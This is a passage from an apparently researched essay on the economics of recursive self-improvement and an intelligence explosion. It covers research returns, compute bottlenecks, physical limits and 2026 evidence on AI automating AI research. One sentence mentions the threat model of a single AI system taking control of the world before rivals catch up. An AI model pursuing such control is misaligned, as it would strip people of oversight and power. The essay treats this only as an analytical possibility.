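| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 5 | 7.3 |
| 10 | 5.2 | 10 | 25 |
| 20 | 6.1 | 20 | 164 |
| Infinitely many | 6.3 | never | never |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. Even when *r* is 2/3, progress never stops, but the tenth doubling takes nearly five years, compared with two and a half months when *r* is 2.

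An *r* above 1 isn't enough for a fast explosion. If *r* is 1.07 and λ is still 0.5, ten doublings take about nine years, only slightly less than the ten years they take when *r* is exactly 1. The speed also depends on the difference between λ and β. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, *r* is 2, as in the first column, but ten doublings take only 3.3 years.

Even if AI systems took over AI research completely, progress could still slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose quickly enough (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*).

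### Falling research productivity

We can estimate *r* without knowing λ and β separately. If *A* and *R* have both grown at steady rates, the growth in effort must have exactly offset the increasing difficulty, and *r* equals the growth rate of *A* divided by the growth rate of *R*.

The best-known evidence on increasing difficulty is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and three other economists, including Jones. It is the source of Thorstad's eighteenfold figure for Moore's law, which means that research productivity, or progress per unit of effort, fell by that factor. Thorstad adds examples from drug research and agriculture. A billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Spending on agricultural research in developed countries rose by over 60% between 1971 and 1991,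 while growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

Thorstad argues that even a slow decline in research productivity becomes very large over many cycles of self-improvement. That is true, but the growth in the number of AI researchers also compounds. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, or about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. Research effort rose eighteenfold, which is only about 4.2 doublings, so each doubling of effort came with about five doublings of transistors, and *r* was roughly 5. If research effort had risen in proportion to the number of transistors, chip progress would have sped up enormously, despite the eighteenfold fall in productivity.

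This doesn't mean that *r* is 5 for AI software. AI software is a different field, and chipmakers also had to build ever more expensive factories. But falling research productivity only shows that β is above zero. Thorstad's evidence is a good reason to doubt Bostrom's assumption that progress gets easier, but a much weaker reason to think that *r* is below 1.

### Estimates for software

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho surveyed methods for estimating how research effort turns into new ideas in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), with case studies ranging from the productivity of whole economies to software. They estimated that *r* was slightly below 1 for computer chess. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. They compared how quickly efficiency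 doubled in several areas of software with the growth of research inputs, and estimated that *r* was between 1 and 4. Davidson and Thomas Houlden later estimated *r* from computer vision, and Ho and Whitfill considered both vision and language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Tadepalli collected these figures and added his own.

| Source | Basis | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
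| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Forethought | several areas of software | none given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

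Only Ho and Whitfill's range for language models lies entirely above 1, and they warn that the data and assumptions in this debate are less reliable than most people realise.

Tadepalli's calculation shows where the uncertainty comes from. To estimate how quickly the same chips can do more work, he relies mainly on the falling price of running open models at a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. After adjusting for better hardware, he estimates that software became about 3.2 times as efficient each year, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6.8. Because that estimate covers few models and a short period, he averages it with three estimates based on training. In two of these, the computing power needed for a given result halves every eight or nine months. The third includes only improvements that work equally well at every scale, and puts the total gain at 2.6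 times over the eleven years to 2023.

The average is about 2.5 times a year, and staff at the leading laboratories grew about 2.4 times a year. The ratio of the two growth rates, measured on a logarithmic scale, is 1.07. However, the periods differ, because the staff figures mostly start in late 2022 and the prices run from April 2024 to November 2025.

Cunningham and colleagues also count the computing power that laboratories use for experiments as part of research effort, and estimate that total effort roughly tripled each year. They take software efficiency to have tripled each year as well, which makes *r* equal to 1. But other efficiency estimates they cite range from 1.5-fold growth a year, for small models, to 10-fold, for the whole process of building a model. With the same growth in effort, *r* would be 0.4 at the low end and 2.1 at the high end, so the choice of efficiency estimate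 alone determines whether the model predicts an explosion.

### If experiments need chips

AI researchers can think of a new algorithm without much hardware, but they usually have to train a model to find out whether it works. If the number of chips is fixed, a million extra researchers might just wait in line for them.

How serious this would be depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how easily labour and computing power can replace each other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a cost-minimising laboratory will raise its ratio of compute to labour by σ%. When σ is above 1, the two are *substitutes*, and researchers can make up for scarce chips, for instance by designing better small experiments. When σ is below 1, they are *complements*, and a shortage of one limits what the other can achieve.

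The usual formula for combining the two inputs, *K* for compute and *L* for labour, is

*R* = [γ*K*^ρ + (1 − γ)*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

and γ is the weight on compute. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes *K*^γ × *L*^(1−γ). The table shows what happens to research effort if the weights are equal and only the number of researchers rises.

| Increase in researchers | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
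| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 times | 1.98 times | 10 times | 30 times |
| 1,000,000 times | 2 times | 1,000 times | about 250,000 times |

With σ at 0.5, adding researchers can at most double research effort. The ceiling is higher when σ is closer to 1. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson considers a ρ of −0.2, which means a σ of about 0.83. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then make software progress about 30 times faster. A year's progress would take about 12 days at first, which many people would call an explosion, but the speed-up could not keep growing.

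Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out how σ changes the condition for runaway growth:

- If σ is above 1, the condition is λ > β, or *r* > 1, as in the simple model.
- If σ equals 1, the condition is (1 − γ)λ > β. With equal weights, *r* has to be above 2.
- If σ is below 1, β has to be negative, meaning that progress makes further progress easier. In that case, a fixed number of human researchers could produce an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

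Whitfill and Wu then estimate σ from the choices of four companies: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the companies responded by using far more compute per employee, that suggests compute and researchers are substitutes. Using 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, they estimate σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34.

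Their second version counts experiments instead of raw computing power. A result from a small model may not hold for a large one, so researchers may need experiments close to the size of the best current models. These experiments became more expensive even as compute became cheaper, because the models grew so quickly. In this version σ is −0.10 (standard error 0.18). The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

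The second version seems closer to how AI research works, but its data are worse. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. This makes the number of large experiments constant by assumption, so once they control for training compute, only the number of employees can respond to prices. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. An Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite has OpenAI spending 90% of its 2024 research and development compute on experiments and 10% on final training runs, a ratio of nine rather than one third. The two figures may define research differently, but a 27-fold difference is too large to ignore.

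Better software might also relieve the bottleneck, because a more efficient algorithm reduces the compute needed for an experiment on a model of a given ability. If researchers need only experiments on models of a given ability, both inputs rise with *A*, and the condition is again *r* > 1, whatever σ is. But if each new idea must work on the most capable current model, and developers use every gain in efficiency to make that model more capable, the number of experiments they can run stays the same. A fixed stock of chips might therefore allow runaway progress in reducing the compute that existing abilities require, without similar progress towards AI++.

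Training can be a bottleneck too. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many algorithmic improvements help large models much more than small ones. They illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals training compute *T* multiplied by either *T* or the quality of algorithms *A*, whichever is smaller. Once *A* exceeds *T*, better algorithms add nothing until someone builds more chips. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit larger models because they expected to have more compute. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have had a reason to look for algorithms that don't depend on more compute.

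Experiments inside AI companies could help to settle whether labour and compute are complements. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of each. An easier option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. If doubling the researchers alone would hardly help but doubling both would speed up progress, the two are complements.

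### More researchers or better ones?

In the simple model, having more researchers can always make up for having less able ones. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

He therefore treats AI research as a collection of tasks and separates two kinds of progress. *Capability* is the share of tasks that AI can do, and *efficiency* is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. A lasting acceleration requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI systems finish their part almost instantly, but progress is still limited by how fast people do the rest. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of AI labour is spread over more tasks.

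The tasks that remain for people can severely limit progress. Suppose AI can do 90% of the tasks, with unlimited computing power. If no task can compensate for another (a σ of zero between tasks), research output rises only tenfold. Thorstad makes the same point about algorithms: if nine-tenths of the component processes can run faster and the rest can't, the whole becomes at most ten times faster. Even a modest ability to work around the missing tasks raises the limit greatly. At Tadepalli's preferred σ of 0.61, research output could rise up to about 370-fold.

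Tadepalli estimates how fast capability is improving using data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures how long software tasks take humans, then finds the task length at which AI succeeds on half of its attempts. This length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to better software and the rest to more compute. He also estimates, from the lengths of METR's test tasks, that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human work. His equivalent of *r* for capability is 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

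Efficiency, with an *r* of 1.07, is therefore the more likely obstacle. Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of values from the ranges he considered plausible, and both conditions held in 49% of them. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the result depends on ranges he chose to cover the published evidence. None of the fifth of combinations with the slowest efficiency progress led to an explosion, while 85% of the fifth with the fastest progress did.

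Tadepalli's calculation leaves out compute for experiments, so the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu studied could stop an explosion even when both of his conditions hold. It also counts better-than-human judgement about which ideas to pursue only as a gain in efficiency. AI systems with such judgement might need far fewer experiments, so progress could be faster than his figures suggest.

### Before AI does all the research

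The condition *r* > 1 applies to a laboratory where AI does essentially all the research. While people still do much of it, doubling the efficiency of AI software raises total research effort by less than a factor of two. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply three quantities and ask whether the result exceeds 1:

- the returns to research effort, *r*
- the percentage rise in research effort from a 1% rise in AI capability
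- the percentage rise in capability from a 1% rise in software efficiency

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. On this scale, the third quantity is about 6.5. If *r* is 1, progress sustains its own acceleration only if each extra ECI point makes research at least 15% more productive.

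Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely too high, but even a fourfold productivity gain over 16 points is only 9% per point, and reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain.

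This is fairly good evidence that progress was not sustaining its own acceleration over that period. It is weaker evidence about the present, because the 9% is an average, and the latest few points may have helped researchers much more than the first few. As AI takes over more of the work, each improvement in AI affects a larger part of the research.

Another way to judge how far away the threshold is would be to look at the share of research budgets spent on running AI researchers. In one of Cunningham and colleagues' formulas, the gain per ECI point equals this share multiplied by a number they put between 0.15 and 0.3. At the high end of that range, laboratories would have to spend at least half of their research budgets on running AI systems to reach the threshold. At the low end, even the whole budget would fall slightly short. The estimate is rough because it combines two separate studies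 of different tasks and models. But it suggests that progress could begin to sustain its own acceleration before AI does all the research, though probably not while AI accounts for only a small part of the budget.

### When the number of chips can grow

Everything so far assumes a fixed stock of chips, which is reasonable for a process that lasts weeks or months. Over several years, AI companies can use their revenue to buy more chips. They can then train larger models, run more experiments and operate more AI researchers, and the resulting systems may earn still more revenue.

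In Cunningham and colleagues' larger model, the strengths of these feedback loops add up. Suppose the software loop has a strength of 0.7, so progress would slow down if it were the only loop, and the loops through revenue and chips have a combined strength of 0.4. The total is 1.1, so progress accelerates. An *r* slightly below 1 therefore makes a runaway process on existing hardware unlikely, but still allows an acceleration that depends on new chips, factories and power stations, which people or machines would first have to build.

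## Could the process run as far as AI++?

Progress in AI software could speed up for years and still end far short of AI++. In the growth model with an *r* of 2, the first ten doublings of efficiency take 5.2 years. If nothing stops progress, thirty more follow in little more than a year, making the software about a trillion times as efficient as the first version. But if the best possible software is only a thousand times as efficient, progress stops at the tenth doubling. It would probably slow a little before that, but for most of the five years the two cases look alike. Even if we measured *r* correctly over those years, we couldn't tell from it whether AI will come to exceed humans by as much as humans exceed mice.

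Thorstad doubts that growth will stay fast while intelligence rises by several *orders of magnitude* (factors of ten). He grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, and he doesn't claim that an explosion is physically impossible. A quantity that grows by 2% a year takes almost 350 years to rise a thousandfold, while one that doubles every two years takes twenty. Thorstad thinks that even exponential growth is often too slow for an explosion, and that most authors have hyperbolic growth in mind.

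Bostrom's model has intelligence growing hyperbolically, but Chalmers's argument requires much slower growth. If AI++ means a hundred times human intelligence and "within decades" means thirty years, intelligence has to double only every four and a half years. Objections to hyperbolic growth don't apply to growth at that rate, but his argument still requires growth to continue through almost seven doublings.

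### Population and transistors

Thorstad's main example of growth that didn't last is world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a model in which continued hyperbolic growth would make the population infinite by 2026. The actual population in 2026 is a little over 8 billion. The United Nations projected in 2019 that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

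The example shows that extrapolating a hyperbolic curve can be badly misleading, but it is weaker evidence that intelligence will hit a limit. Population growth slowed largely because people chose to have fewer children, not because the Earth could not feed more people. In Chalmers's terms, that is closer to a motivational defeater than to a structural obstacle.

Past growth is a good reason to expect intelligence to plateau eventually, but it is very weak evidence of how high the plateau will be. A rise in population from 1.6 billion to 11 billion is less than three doublings, whereas the number of transistors on the best chips doubled about 25 times between 1972 and 2022, from 3,500 to 114 billion. If intelligence stopped growing after three doublings, it would reach eight times its starting value. After 25, it would be far past any plausible threshold for AI++.

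### How close are the physical limits?

Thorstad expects physical limits to slow AI, just as they are slowing Moore's law. Packing more transistors into a chip makes it harder to power and cool, new factories cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Even if engineers get around these problems, they will still need time to mine materials, build plants and generate electricity.

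All of this is true of chips, but we also need to know how far away the limits are. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, estimates this for chips and software.

| What improves | Possible gain | Basis of the estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Efficiency of chips, with current technology | about 200 times | an Epoch AI estimate |
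| Efficiency of chips, with any conventional technology | about 3 million times | the minimum energy needed to erase information |
| Number of chips, using energy on Earth | about 300,000 times | a larger share of electricity, and far more solar power |
| Number of chips, using all the sun's energy | a further billion times | solar power collected in space |
| Software | about a trillion times, possibly more | comparison with human learning, plus guesses |

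The second row comes from Landauer's limit, a law of physics that allows at most about 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule of energy. If each arithmetic operation erases about ten bits, a chip can perform at most 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Today's chips perform about 10¹³. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, might allow even more operations per joule than this limit.

Thorstad is right that known methods of making chips are close to exhausted, since a 200-fold gain is less than eight doublings. The laws of physics allow much more, but only with technology that nobody has yet. A software explosion would run on existing chips, so limits on transistors would not stop it. The physical limits on hardware therefore seem more likely to delay progress to AI++ than to stop it permanently.

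### Is a steady rise in chess ratings a small gain?

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources used to produce it. He relies on *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, in which Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) studied chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. They found that computing power explained between 49% and 94% of the improvement in these fields, but that it had to grow exponentially to produce linear gains. Thorstad suggests that exponential growth in intelligence would therefore require computing power to grow faster than exponentially, and that hyperbolic growth would require even more.

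In chess and Go, the linear gains are in Elo rating. If a draw counts as half a win, a player with a lead of *d* Elo points has odds of winning of 10^(*d*/400) to 1.

| Lead in Elo points | Odds | Expected score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

If a chess program gains 40 Elo points a year, its rating rises linearly, but its odds of beating its original version multiply by ten every decade. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) illustrates this with an invented rating called "ExpElo", which compares players by the ratio of their ratings instead of the difference. Both ratings give the same predictions about who will win, but linear progress in Elo is exponential in ExpElo. An earlier post in the series had used more than 30 years of linear progress in chess as an example of diminishing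 returns. The same record could equally well illustrate exponential growth, so we can't tell from it whether the gains were small.

This reply is less convincing for weather. Extending a useful forecast from five days to six adds one day, however we rescale the graph. Small errors multiply from day to day, so each extra day requires much greater precision, and a more intelligent forecaster would face the same difficulty. In fields like this, AI++ might not achieve much more than AI+.

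Thorstad's evidence is also mainly about hardware, while a software explosion depends on better algorithms. According to *benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, algorithms explain about half of the chess program Stockfish's rating gain over eight years. Transistor counts rose 33-million-fold without a comparable rise in intelligence, perhaps because for most of that time nobody had learning algorithms that could make good use of the hardware.

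Thorstad asks believers in an intelligence explosion to name a measure of performance that grows exponentially, and says no one has offered a plausible one. METR's measure of the length of tasks AI systems can do is now a reasonable candidate, since it has doubled steadily. But it has the same problem of scale as Elo, because a system that can do tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as intelligent.

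Even if Thorstad is right that each doubling of software efficiency adds only one point of intelligence, an explosion could still happen, because if the doublings come faster and faster, so do the points. This process could continue as long as better software kept leading to still better software, which depends on *r*. But slow returns would make the ceiling on efficiency matter much more. If the ceiling is a trillionfold gain, or about 40 doublings, intelligence would rise by about 40 points and then stop. Whether that is enough to reach AI++ depends on how much one point is worth, which no one has measured.

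### Speed and numbers instead of intelligence

Chalmers argues that even if algorithms stop improving, greater speed and numbers could still lead to AI++. His example is a being that does five years of the Manhattan Project's work in a second. He adds that it would be even more powerful if hundreds of AI+ systems replaced the project's geniuses.

We can roughly check whether physics allows this. Tom Davidson estimates that a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 20 watts. That makes the brain slightly more efficient than today's chips and about a million times less efficient than Landauer's limit allows. If we take 300 geniuses, Chalmers's being needs about 5 × 10²⁵ operations a second. That would use nearly five trillion watts on today's chips, more than all the world's power stations generate, but less than two million watts at Landauer's limit, roughly what a thousand homes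 use.

The being would also need to think far faster than a person, or divide the work among more minds. Yudkowsky thought it possible to think a million times faster than a human, and at that speed the project's five years of work would take under three minutes.

Human brains seem to be far from the physical limits on speed and energy use. The Manhattan Project is an awkward example of what faster thinking could achieve, because most of its money went on factories that produced uranium and plutonium. Someone who finished all the thinking in a second would still have to wait for the factories. Mathematics and software are much better examples, because thinking is most of the work.

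It is also unclear how far speed and numbers can substitute for greater intelligence. Marcus Hutter argued in the symposium that the boundary between speed and intelligence is hard to draw. Chalmers agrees, but suggests that we can separate faster hardware from better algorithms reasonably well and then stipulate which counts as intelligence. That definition still leaves open what a large number of fast minds could do.

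In Davidson's illustration of the trade-off between researchers' ability and their number, making researchers one standard deviation more able has the same effect as tripling their number, and speeds up progress by a factor of 1.5. He assumes that every further standard deviation has the same effect, so ten would be equivalent to having 59,000 times as many researchers and would make progress 58 times faster. This is a sensible way to compare researchers of fairly similar ability. It may not work far above the human range, where, as one reader objected, the best AI systems might make discoveries that no number of humans could make in the same time. If so, AI+ systems can't replace AI++ just by being fast and numerous, though they could still transform every field in which they don't have to wait for equipment.

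### How much room is left in software?

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to estimate the length of a software explosion. Its simulation starts when a company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. The stock of chips stays fixed, as in the simple growth model. The result depends on how much automation speeds up progress at first, the value of *r*, and how far software is from its limits.

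Davidson and Houlden put that distance at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of efficiency. They treat each order of magnitude as about a year of AI progress at recent rates, including the progress that now comes from extra chips, so the range equals about 6 to 16 years of progress. For comparison, about seven and a half years passed between GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that struggled to stay on topic for a page, and GPT-6 Astra.

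Part of the estimate comes from comparing AI with the brain. A person's lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ operations. In March 2025, Forethought assumed that GPT-6, which did not yet exist, would take 10²⁹ operations to train. If each operation were as useful as one in the brain, GPT-6 would learn 100,000 times less efficiently than a person, so software could improve by at least five orders of magnitude.

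The rest comes from guesses about how far software could surpass the brain. People spend only a small part of their lives on focused study, and the brain gets too little training for its size. Davidson and Houlden guess that better data could make learning 3 to 300 times as efficient, and a fundamentally better learning algorithm 3 to 30 times. Multiplying the low guesses for all the factors gives about four orders of magnitude, and multiplying the high ones gives 14, though Davidson and Houlden originally calculated 12. They reduced the top of the range to 10 because the higher figure seemed extreme and some gains might overlap.

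A reader on the forum LessWrong asked why the learning algorithm could improve by 30 times but not by 300 or three million, since physical limits hardly constrain the answer. The reader also complained that a 40-page paper with a statistical simulation made such guesses look more rigorous than they were. Davidson replied that the model is only four lines of code, but conceded that this part of the estimate was "especially ungrounded". He had interviewed people with relevant expertise and asked them to guess, and he accepted that the range should be much wider.

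He also reran the simulation with the top of the range raised from 10 to 16 orders of magnitude above the brain. This noticeably raised the chance of a long burst of progress but barely changed the chance of a short one. A better estimate of the ceiling would therefore help much more in predicting whether progress could reach AI++ than in predicting whether it will accelerate.

Past efficiency gains suggest caution about the high end. Epoch AI found that training a model as good as GPT-2 became about a hundred times cheaper over three years, and it did not confirm a much larger gain at any level of performance. But these studies measure the cost of reproducing an old ability, which can't fall for ever. An explosion needs better models from the same chips, and the limit on that may be much higher. Davidson agreed that this weakens the argument from history. One reader pointed out that the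 cost of transistors fell by about eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005.

Progress might stop well before any ceiling. Davidson thinks there is a good chance that *r* will fall below 1 somewhere along ten orders of magnitude, especially if experiments need more chips. Their median estimate is only 1.2, so a small drop would be enough. Data could also be a problem, since much recent progress came from training on the existing store of human writing, and automated researchers won't find another store like it. They could write exercises aimed at the skills a model lacks, which might work better than web pages, but the simulation doesn't model this. Davidson called the treatment of data one of its biggest weaknesses.

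Systems that can already do all AI research would probably surpass the best humans in many fields after even six more years' worth of progress, compressed into a much shorter time. Sixteen years' worth might reach AI++. These estimates use recent progress as a rough measure of intelligence, because a millionfold gain in efficiency measures how much less compute training needs, not how intelligent the best system will be.

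### An explosion that stops at AI+

Suppose the easy software improvements run out soon after the first AI+. On Davidson and Houlden's definition, a company that began with 1,000 researchers would have the equivalent of 900,000 as soon as it automated their work. If the software then came to need only a thousandth of the computing power, the same chips could do the work of 900 million researchers, each at least as able as the best human. But each further improvement would be so much harder to find than the last that these systems' successors would be only slightly more intelligent.

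To outside observers, the first months would look like the start of a full explosion. New models would arrive faster and faster, then more slowly, even though far more researchers were working on them. Mathematics and software would advance enormously. Medicine would advance too, but clinical trials would still take time. People might still be able to follow an AI+ system's reasoning if it explained each step, as students can follow proofs they could never have found, whereas a mouse can't follow human reasoning at all.

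The pause might not be permanent, because AI+ systems could design better chips and help to build more factories and power stations. Forethought estimates that better software alone could multiply effective computing power by 10¹², and that better software and chip technology together could multiply it by 10¹⁸. Adding more chips would raise that to 10²³ with energy collected on Earth, or 10³² with all the energy of the sun. Hardware gains would come much more slowly than software gains, but Chalmers allows decades for the step to AI++, so his premise could still hold if the pause lasted several years.

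A slower route would still change what the first AI+ could do. Thorstad points out that it would give rival projects time to compete and people time to learn about the systems and respond. It would also weaken the argument that a single system could take control of the world before anyone else caught up.

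## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

By late 2026, AI systems were doing a large share of the work at the companies that build them. For this to be evidence of an intelligence explosion, progress would also have to be accelerating, and we would need good reason to think AI was the cause. A company could hand most of its work to AI and still improve its models no faster than before, because the remaining work limits the pace or because new ideas have become harder to find.

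The cause of any speedup is hard to establish because staff and computing power are growing too. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the staff of the leading laboratories has grown two- to threefold a year, the world's AI computing capacity more than threefold, and the compute used to train models four- to fivefold. Any of these could speed up progress without AI doing any research. A constant pace is also hard to interpret, because if ideas are getting harder to find, AI may be supplying the extra effort that keeps progress from slowing down.

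People use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things, as Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill point out in a METR (2026) research note. Some use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for faster-than-exponential growth or for research without humans. Cunningham and Whitfill prefer to ask whether there is a *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI systems could keep speeding up progress even if staff, compute and other outside inputs did not grow. A tool that doubled every researcher's output once would not qualify, because progress would then continue at the faster pace without speeding up further.

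### How long a task can AI complete?

METR's time horizon, the length of task on which a model succeeds half the time, is the best-known measure of what AI systems can do unaided. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, so METR finds this length by fitting a curve to each model's results. A 12-hour horizon means that the model fails about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person 12 hours, not that the model works for 12 hours.

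Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), an account of how the company uses its own models, reports that they can do increasingly long tasks. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could do four-minute tasks. A year later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do tasks of about an hour and a half, and a year after that, Claude Opus 4.6 could do 12-hour tasks. Anthropic concludes that improvement is accelerating, because the length of tasks AI can do now doubles about every four months instead of every seven, as before.

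That is an acceleration, but its timing makes it unlikely that AI's help with research caused it. On Anthropic's figures, the horizon doubled about four and a half times in the first of those two years and three times in the second. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, put 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at only an hour, which would make the two years nearly equal. Either way, horizons were already growing at the faster rate before February 2025, when Claude still wrote only a few per cent of the code that Anthropic adopted.

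It is unclear whether the doubling time has shortened since then. METR tested the model Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026 and could establish only that its horizon was at least 16 hours. To locate the 50% point, METR needs enough tasks that a model usually fails, and it has too few long ones, so it regards any value above 16 hours as unreliable. The measure stopped giving reliable values at about the time AI took over most of the coding at Anthropic, which is the period we most want to know about.

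### Tests of research skill

Companies also test their models on pieces of AI research. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same tests for correctness. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

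These results are good evidence that Claude has become better than people at this job. They don't mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times faster, and Anthropic warns against reading them that way. The size of the gain depends on how wasteful the starting code was, and engineers have already worked hard on the code that trains commercial models. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a program that uses a chip at 50% efficiency, which no optimiser can make more than twice as fast.

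Optimising code also suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check every attempt. Cunningham and colleagues describe the companies' own test results as mixed. Models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on optimisation problems, but they solved few of the complex debugging problems.

Anthropic has also given a group of Claude agents a more open-ended problem in AI safety, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Results were scored from 0%, the weak supervisor's own performance, to 100%, the strong model's performance when it learns from correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% in a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. They proposed and ran all the experiments themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly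 to full-sized models. The result is impressive, but much research, unlike this problem, has no score to maximise.

To test judgement, Anthropic looked for moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked them to propose the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, decided whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's step better in 51% of the 129 cases, and Mythos Preview's in 64%.

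Anthropic picked moments where the person had chosen badly, so a score of 51% doesn't show that the model's judgment equals a researcher's overall. It also ran the test on 127 moments where the person's choice was already strong, and there the models did better only about 20% of the time. If a tenth of a researcher's decisions are bad ones, a model that scores 64% on those and 20% on the rest would improve on the researcher's choice about 24% of the time. That could make it a useful adviser, but a laboratory that always followed its advice would probably do worse. The rise from 51% to 64% in about five months is more significant than either figure, since the choice of moments favoured both models equally.

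Outside studies of AI's research ability have had mixed results. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study by Si and colleagues in which reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones. They also cite Trehan and Chopra, who followed four attempts at autonomous research and found weaknesses in both choosing what to do and doing it.

### How much of the work does AI do?

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. The typical engineer was merging eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

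Counting output can also overstate the speedup when AI does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. But Anthropic lists this among the jobs that nobody would have done without Claude, so Claude did not save four years of work. The fixes were presumably worth something, but less than four years of an engineer's time, or Anthropic would have assigned an engineer to them.

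In September 2026, Anthropic published a broader measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where people do everything, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, solves it and deploys the solution without human involvement. At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. Anthropic found no area in which Claude was fully autonomous.

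These percentages depend on how one divides research into tasks and weights them, and there is no standard list of tasks. Epoch AI has explained that the database economists normally use, which describes about 1,000 American jobs, is far too general to track the automation of AI research. If Claude leads the 26% of tasks that are easiest to hand over, the effect on progress could be small.

Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. The rise in the ratings is probably more reliable than their level, because a model that rates too high now would have done so in February too. Outsiders may soon be able to check the ratings, as Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of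 its own staff.

OpenAI made a similar claim in *Research acceleration*, also in September 2026. By its own measurements, it had achieved its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still direct the work and set priorities. In its coverage of the announcement, Help Net Security reported that more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed human intervention.

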